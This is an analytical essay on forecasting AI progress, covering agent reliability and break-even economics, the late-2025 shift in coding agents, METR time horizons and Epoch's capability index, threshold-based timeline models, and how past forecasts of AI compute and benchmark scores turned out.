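Zhao gave two open models the same problem in a short and a long version. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared first steps when the problem was longer. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt.

Users have to check everything an agent does if it fails at random, but they can learn which tasks not to give it if it always fails on the same ones. Zhao cites a finding that on 83% of METR's tasks, repeated runs by the same agent all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A success rate of 50% therefore often means that an agent can do about half the tasks dependably and the rest hardly ever.

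### The break-even point

Take a job that a person can do by hand in 60 minutes. If an AI does it, the person spends 10 minutes checking the result, and each failure costs a further F minutes. With a success rate of p, the AI saves time if:

10 + (1 − p)·F < 60

If the check catches every failure and the person then does the job by hand, F is 60 minutes and the AI saves time when its success rate is above 17%. If F is 300 minutes, perhaps because a faulty program reaches customers, the AI saves time only above 83%. A forecaster who knew that next year's model would succeed 60% of the time would still need to know F to say whether anyone should use it.

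F depends heavily on how easily people notice errors. Suppose a failure wastes 60 minutes if the check catches it and 600 if it doesn't. A check that catches 95% of failures gives an average F of 87 minutes and a threshold of 43%. If it catches only half, F is 330 minutes and the threshold is 85%. The threshold also rises with the price of the AI. If running it costs as much as 20 minutes of the worker's time, the original thresholds of 17% and 83% become 50% and 90%. If checking takes as long as doing the job, the AI saves no time even if it never fails.

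The next table combines this calculation with the way errors compound over a 100-step job. The error rate halves with each row.

| Errors per step | Job succeeds | Minutes saved if a failure costs 60 | Minutes saved if a failure costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | −2 | −210 |
| 1% | 37% | 12 | −140 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 26 | −68 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 37 | −16 |
| 0.125% | 88% | 43 | 15 |

When each failure loses a lot of time, the AI goes from wasting more than an hour per job to saving a quarter of an hour over the last two halvings of its failure rate. In Ord's model, the failure rate halves whenever METR's time horizon doubles, so two halvings would take about seven months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. A firm that tried the agent at the start of those seven months would have been right to give up on it, but by the end the AI would have saved the firm time.

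A forum post, *Agent economics*, argues that cheaper AI does little to make up for unreliability on long tasks, even though a failed run can be restarted. On Ord's model, an agent with half-life h needs an average of 2^(t/h) attempts to complete a task of length t. That is two attempts for a task as long as its half-life, 16 for one four times as long, and about 1,000 for one ten times as long. The cost of hiring a person grows only in proportion to the task's length. Halving the price of each run therefore extends the longest task worth giving to an agent by only one half-life.

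That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a constant failure rate. With Hamilton's curve and a κ of 0.6, the same two long tasks need about 5 and 16 attempts. Retries would then help much more, as long as someone can easily identify the successful run.

### Coding agents in November 2025

Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in February 2025. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that he didn't make it his everyday tool for the next nine months because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly speed him up. On 24 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which got most of his daily coding problems right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models did much the same for its own agent, Codex, that month. Willison was referring to these models when he wrote of an invisible line. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison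 (2026) recalls that the agents often made mistakes before that month but were reliable enough for everyday work afterward.

Benchmark scores barely reflected this change in reliability. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates the change, scored 77.2%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the models Willison found reliable, scored 77.9%.

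Other programmers described the same change. Willison quotes a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, explained the change by the way errors compound. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he said that an agent has some probability of making a mistake every couple of minutes and that OpenAI had been working to lower it. He thought that progress was fairly continuous, but that around December the models became reliable enough for OpenAI's staff to trust them with a significant part of their work.

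These are the impressions of enthusiasts and one seller. Records of use are more mixed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects and put the share at 22% to 29% by 21 February 2026. It also found that most of the adoption had taken place between March and October 2025. If the two estimates are comparable, the share grew by about two percentage points a month across the supposed turning point, no faster than before.

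These figures include a project whether someone tried an agent once or uses it daily, so they could easily fail to show a shift from trying agents to relying on them. The number of commits, or saved changes to a project's code, better measures how much people use an agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code from March to November 2025 and 886,122 from December to April. The monthly average nearly doubled, though use had been growing throughout 2025 and the two counts come from different snapshots of the data.

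The clearest sign of a change is in Anthropic's own figures. In February 2026, the company reported that weekly Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January and that annualised revenue from the product had more than doubled, to above $2.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). This fits Willison's memory that many people tried out the new models over the December holidays and started using them for real work in January. Without figures for late 2025, though, it's hard to say how much of this was faster growth and how much was the continuation of an existing boom.

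Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen the date. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, called November "a great surprise". Anthropic and OpenAI had been offering coding agents for months, so they evidently expected the agents to become useful, but that doesn't mean they predicted when. Dubois identified the threshold only after OpenAI had passed it.

People can miss such a line even after a model has crossed it. On 25 September 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Willison reassured an audience of developers that designing a game people enjoy was still a human skill. Within a month he had told the model to make a dull strategy game of his a lot more fun, and it did so after 12 hours of playtesting and rebalancing.

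### What coding scores leave out

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgement, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

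METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. On that scale, the AI models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were clumsy or ignored the project's conventions. Some of these failures take much more work to fix than others, but the acceptance rate counts them all equally. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many changes that would have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. If a maintainer can tidy up such a change in a few minutes, the newer model is more useful at the same acceptance rate, because F is smaller.

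The gap may be smaller today. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly before the models that impressed Willison. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after the first review. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, and this evidence faded when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

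Still, the finding helps explain a 2025 METR result. Open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. If half of such solutions would not have passed review, and developers had to read them all to find out which, a slowdown is less surprising.

Scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends dropping the benchmark because its problems have increasingly leaked into training data, which inflates scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular fix, so it can reject a different fix that works just as well.

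### Self-driving cars

Programmers could start using coding agents while they still failed fairly often, because a bad result could be thrown away before it did any harm. A self-driving car's mistakes on a public road can't be undone. If a trip saves the passenger 20 minutes of driving and the average failure does harm equivalent to losing 200,000 minutes, the car has to succeed on 99.99% of trips to break even.

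Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2016, test drivers in California had to take over about once every 5,100 miles, according to the company's report to the state. At that rate, the cars would have completed 99.8% of ten-mile trips without a takeover, which would be a nearly perfect score on a benchmark made of such trips. But a service offering 100,000 of these trips a day would have needed about 200 takeovers a day, some of them to prevent a crash. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

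Going from 99.8% to 99.99% reliability adds only about a fifth of a percentage point, but it means cutting failures by a factor of about 20, or a little over four halvings. If failures halve every year, that takes more than four years. If they halve as quickly as METR's time horizons have recently doubled, it would take about 16 months. The history of self-driving cars therefore shows why it is useful to count the remaining halvings, though it is a poor guide to how long each one will take in another field.

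### How fast organisations adopt

AI can meet resistance even after it becomes reliable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people still resist self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor et al. don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to find out which ones institutions could safely shorten.

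Narayanan and Kapoor had made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that in safety-critical fields, use lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored well in the company's validation but failed in hospitals. This is at least as much evidence that scores mislead as that hospitals are slow to adopt tools. A hospital may hesitate over the next such tool because it is estimating F correctly.

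The strongest evidence against their view comes from programming. Coding agents took off in 2025 and had left traces in about a quarter of GitHub projects by February 2026, and the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks of programmers finding it reliable. What the models could do had been the limit for programmers like Willison. But programming is close to the easiest case for adoption, because one person can start using an agent without asking a regulator, and automatic tests catch many of its mistakes. A forecaster can't assume that a court or a hospital would adopt agents as quickly.

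Even where people adopt AI quickly, the benefit can grow more slowly than the amount of work they produce. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that this makes it plausible that coding agents had more than doubled what an individual researcher there could achieve. That would be a very large gain, but much smaller than the increase in code.

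Many people who expect superintelligence soon think that organisational limits will matter much less. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) summarises their argument that although electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, AI systems far more capable than any human would transform the world very shortly after arriving. Nobody can test this yet, because so far people have been adopting tools that they choose, install and supervise.

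Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such systems are as close as benchmarks suggest. They see a growing gap between tasks that a program can check and open-ended ones, and when they had leading agents carry out AI research from start to finish, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That result is about the agents' abilities, so it is a reason to expect slower progress in AI itself. It doesn't show that organisations would be slow to use an agent whose papers the reviewers accepted.

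## From a capability trend to a date

The best evidence that capability is predictable comes from plotting a measure of it against time instead of compute. Outsiders don't know how much compute most leading models took, and much of the recent improvement came from better methods and reinforcement learning. A line fitted to release dates includes all of these gains, so forecasters don't have to separate them. On METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index, the lines have stayed fairly straight for years at a time, and when they have bent, they have become steeper. Forecasters have plenty of data for estimating how fast such a line will keep rising, but to get a date from it they also have to decide how high it has to go, and they have almost no data on that.

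### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula, which is equivalent to:

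success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are constants fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, an example discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's authors. This figure reflects how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR times also start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who already knew it might need much less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems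 don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. At 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). When METR published its results for GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. This 5.5-fold gap implies a β of about 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% success gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a single faulty task could distort the answer.

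To find the doubling time, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, on a vertical axis where each step is a doubling, and fits a straight line. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't build exponential growth into them.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, each model gets an ability, and Epoch AI chooses all of them together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the actual ones:

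expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27% on it, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if each shares tests with other models. As older benchmarks fill up with perfect scores, Epoch can add harder ones and keep the same scale.

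The units of Epoch's capability scores are arbitrary, because Epoch set the scale by assigning scores to two models. A score of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular job a model can do. METR at least measures its time horizon in hours of human work, but it covers a narrower set of tasks.

According to Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. Among other models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. The 90% interval for a recent leading model is about three points either way, or less than three months of progress at the faster rate. The trend is very regular by the standards of single benchmarks.

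### When and why the trends steepened

When METR first published its method in March 2025, it estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. Between these two publications, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave estimates for several periods from nearly the same data.

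| Published | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months |

A forecaster in January 2026 could have defended any doubling time from three months to more than six, depending on the start date of the trend line. The November figure suggests that the faster pace was more than a brief spurt, but it is longer than the shortest of January's doubling times, so it isn't evidence that the trend steepened again during 2026.

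The choice of tasks also changed the slope. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper.

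Some of the apparent steepening may have been gradual. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might produce 8-hour horizons by then, but he saw no jump of that size.

Epoch AI looked for a break more systematically in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described Epoch's own index, METR's horizons and a set of maths benchmarks. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Those curves imply that progress will keep getting faster, while the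 two lines imply that it has already settled at a new, faster pace.

The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, didn't speed up. Models taking it get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up. Still, anyone forecasting a skill that is hard to check should be cautious about assuming the faster trend applies.

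The argument over 2026 is mostly about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR rejected the idea of only a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

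These two accounts lead to only modestly different dates. The recent trend on Anthropic's internal index is about 29 points a year. If that is twice the earlier rate, dprkay's slope would be about 24 points a year, and gaining another 20 points would take ten months instead of eight. The accounts diverge more over several years, because AI-assisted research could make the trend even steeper, whereas a jump from a larger model happens once.

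### How reliable the horizons are

The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that task suite. People had completed only 5 of the suite's 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. For the others, METR estimated how long people would take, and about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

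The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the older figures. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice what Kinniment and colleagues estimated. Probably either the older suite overstated the horizon of Opus 4.6, or the same model would get a shorter horizon on the new tasks.

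The shape of the fitted curve can also change the estimated horizon in odd ways. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, which made its curve shallower. When METR changed those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, and leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it by 40%.

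These errors change a horizon substantially but shift a forecast date only slightly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, cutting the horizon by 40% delays every later milestone by less than three months. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

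Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remained untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the error would grow with task length, which would change the slope of the trend.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a curve that could bend, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen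 groups of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used.

They don't dispute the exponential growth, and for the strongest models their fitted curves nearly match the standard ones. But the longest tasks anyone has tested take a person about 30 hours, and the trend beyond that length depends on how much harder longer tasks are. If tasks lasting a week are hardly more difficult than tasks lasting a day, the horizon could rise quickly through that range while models improved at their usual pace. It could also stall without any slowdown in the models if difficulty rises steeply. Extending the line to a month of work therefore requires extrapolating both how quickly models improve and how difficulty grows with the time a task takes a person.

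Lewis (2026), *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A forecaster can still ask when a model will reach a stated horizon or score. But a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, and extrapolating separately on each scale gives different dates.

Horizons on METR's tasks may not track ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the models' scores on Epoch's index implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated that the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for a leading model of 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

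METR would probably agree that there is a gap. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, ordinary work at OpenAI would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October, which would mean that the horizon for ordinary work is also doubling more slowly, whereas METR had found similar growth rates in other fields. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the growth rates differ, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses. Still, his figures are a good reason to allow for a slower doubling time when using METR's trend to predict when a profession will be automated.

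### The formula for a date

If the horizon is H today and doubles every T months, then after m months it will be H × 2^(m/T). Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for m gives:

months = T × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

The table starts from 27 hours and uses both of METR's headline doubling times. A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
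|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| One work-year | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Ten work-years | 9.5 | 34 | 67 |

For the first two thresholds, the dates run from about September 2027 to the middle of 2030, a spread of 34 months. Starting from the earliest date, raising the threshold from a work-month to a work-year adds 13 months, and slowing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7 adds 9. Making both changes adds another 12 months on top of those, because each extra doubling takes longer at the slower rate. Splitting those 12 months equally attributes about 19 months of the spread to the threshold and 15 to the rate.

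New measurements should narrow the dispute over the rate. In six months, the horizon should be about 86 hours at the faster pace and 49 hours at the slower one. If METR can still measure horizons that long to within a factor of 1.3, it will be able to tell the two paces apart. The measurements won't show whether an AI needs a one-month or a one-year horizon to run a software project, because that depends on how people divide up the work and how often someone can check it.

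The date also depends on the success rate a job requires. If the time horizon at 50% success stays 5.5 times as long as the horizon at 80%, as it is for GPT-5, models will be able to do a job that requires 80% success 2.5 doublings after one that requires 50%, or 9 months later at the faster pace. A job that requires 99% would come about eight doublings after the 50% job, which is more than two years. The 99% estimate is very rough, because Hamilton's curve and METR's differ 20-fold at that level, and that difference alone shifts the date by 16 months.

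Testing models near these thresholds will also get harder. Having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. If each task took a work-month, the total would be 16,700 hours. If each took a work-year, METR would have to wait a year for its first human completion times, and the horizon would grow tenfold in that time if it doubled every 3.6 months.

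Epoch's index rises in a straight line, so the formula is simpler. The number of years remaining is the points still needed divided by the points gained per year. The score needed for unattended bookkeeping is uncertain by 20 points, which spreads the date over 17 months if the index rises 14 points a year, but over 40 months if it rises 6. Halving that uncertainty would narrow the range of dates as much as doubling the speed of progress.

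### Milestones with a known height

The same calculation works for compute. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year:

years = ln(threshold / present compute) / ln g

Suppose someone asks when a developer will first train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold is part of the question, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess it. The long-run trend gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run of December 2026. Compute on that trend grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, which means it doubles every 5.5 months and would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around the middle of 2027. If the starting figure is off by a factor of two, the date moves by about half a year.

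Now suppose someone asks when there will be enough compute to train a model that can do all of a researcher's job. The trend is the same, but the compute required is unknown. If plausible estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, the predicted dates span 4.6 years, even if everyone agrees on the current level of compute and its growth rate.

Compute is easier to forecast mainly because people tend to ask when it will reach a stated amount, whereas they ask when capability will be "enough". Compute has not grown more smoothly or predictably than capability in this comparison. The compute record stalled after 2018, and METR's horizon has recently doubled faster than compute. At 3.6 months per doubling, a thousandfold uncertainty in the required horizon would spread the dates over three years, less than the same uncertainty in required compute would.

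### Four models that produce dates

Forecasters have tried several ways to estimate the missing threshold. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a 2020 draft for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as the compute required to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had at least some data for projecting spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, but she had no transformative system to measure, so she based her estimates of the threshold on comparisons with biology.

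Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest was the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Between them were estimates for training a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain. She gave each anchor a weight and got a median date of around 2050.

The choice of anchor matters far more than the growth rates. Training compute growing 4.5 times a year would take 26 years to go from the lowest anchor to the highest, if growth could last that long. Within the neural-network anchors, the crucial assumption is how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback on its performance. Training compute grows in proportion to this amount, and Cotra considered values from about a second to years. A model learning to predict a word gets feedback at once, while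 one learning to run a company might not.

Epoch's Direct Approach uses the measured scaling law for loss instead of biology. It requires that a model pass for a person over text of some assumed length. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, doubling that length takes about 100 times the compute, or three years of growth at 4.5 times a year. If the required length is uncertain by a factor of ten, the compute is uncertain by a factor of nearly five million, or about ten years of growth.

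Better algorithms would shorten those periods, but the required length would still affect the date more than any plausible measurement error in the scaling law. The method also requires a guess at how much more text a human judge would need than a perfect one. A model would pass sooner with a less perceptive judge.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, based its December 2025 AI Futures Model on METR's time horizons. It had called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The model extends the growth in horizons until AI can take over all the coding at a leading developer, and accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. The modellers have data on past horizons and research inputs, but they have to assume how long a horizon full automation of coding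 requires and whether each doubling will be easier than the one before.

The assumption about later doublings can matter most. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time. After n doublings, the total is:

months = 3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

A one-year horizon then arrives in 17 months instead of 22. A horizon of 100 work-years arrives in 27 months instead of 46, and any threshold, however high, is reached within 36 months. If doublings get easier in this way, the required horizon hardly affects the date, and the forecast depends on the size of the reduction. Existing data can't determine that size because steady and accelerating growth still fit about equally well, as Epoch's comparison of curves showed.

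In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a version with only eight parameters, which gives a date of around 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development, according to METR. His model links the automated share of the work to effective compute through an S-curve:

share / (1 − share) = (E / E₅₀)^v

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of the work, and v sets how steeply the share it can do rises with E. Past growth in compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency can help us estimate E. Kwa has to assume values for E₅₀ and v, because nobody has yet observed the full rise.

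The steepness, v, is probably the most influential assumption. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 10 times the effective compute if v is 2 and about 100 times if v is 1. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes about one year in the first case and two in the second, ignoring any speedup from automated research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls Kwa's model a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between the two models' dates would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts.

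## How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of models that predict when transformative AI will arrive. But forecasters have predicted training costs, chip prices, test scores and revenue one to five years ahead, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. If inputs are easier to predict than capabilities, forecasts of training costs should have been more accurate than forecasts of test scores. In the largest tournament that covered training costs and test scores, forecasters badly underestimated both.

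### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term political and economic questions, and 89 were experts on AI or other possible sources of catastrophe. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for the best arguments.

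By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
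| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar compares these with Epoch AI's figure of $60 million for 2023, the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took about 2.5 times as much compute and would have cost $150 million at the same price per unit of compute. The superforecasters' median was therefore already too low by a factor of about four, and the experts' by about 2.5, a year before the forecast date.

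The two groups' forecasts for 2030 look worse. Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Training Grok 4 had already cost around $500 million by July 2025.

Forecasters also underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that by 2023 the figure was already above the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. They had given such an outcome roughly a one-in-twenty chance or less, so it was a bigger surprise than any of the three benchmark scores. Part of the gap arose because the question asked for retail prices, and large buyers pay less. But some participants had also relied on old data and unknowingly forecast prices higher than those already on offer.

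The teams' written reasons help explain why they forecast such low training costs. Costs had seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years, and the largest runs had fallen far behind OpenAI's 2018 trend. Participants concluded from the failure of that trend that growth doesn't last, just as growth was resuming. They also expected tighter budgets at technology companies and a shortage of text. One team thought GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, but it took about 40 times as much compute. Discussion may have made the forecasts less accurate. According to a comment under the Planned Obsolescence post, the experts began with much higher forecasts for 2030 and lowered them after talking to the others.

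### Input forecasts that followed the trend

Forecasters who trusted the trend did better on spending. In 2020, Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. If Grok 4 was that run, her forecast was too high by a factor of two over five years, while the tournament's superforecasters were off by a factor of four over two years.

She did much worse on algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later estimates and finds that she was close on spending and on compute per dollar. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's estimate is about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold, so her forecast was about 65 times too low. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and had warned readers that she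 had researched this input least. The tournament's superforecasters expected the compute an image classifier needs for a given result to halve every 1.6 years. An Epoch analysis published two months after the tournament estimated that it had historically halved every nine months.

In an older set of forecasts, compute was no easier to predict than AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute. The biggest surprises included compute, economic indicators, and text and image benchmarks. However, the compute questions were about the performance per dollar of the best chip or the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, so they are weak evidence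 of how well anyone could have forecast the size of the largest AI training run.

### Test scores a year ahead

Forecasts of AI test scores have ranged from very accurate to far off, sometimes on the same test. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores of June 2022. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, and the results were 50% and 68%. Steinhardt's own MATH forecast had been even lower. He made new forecasts the next year, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts, close to the middle.

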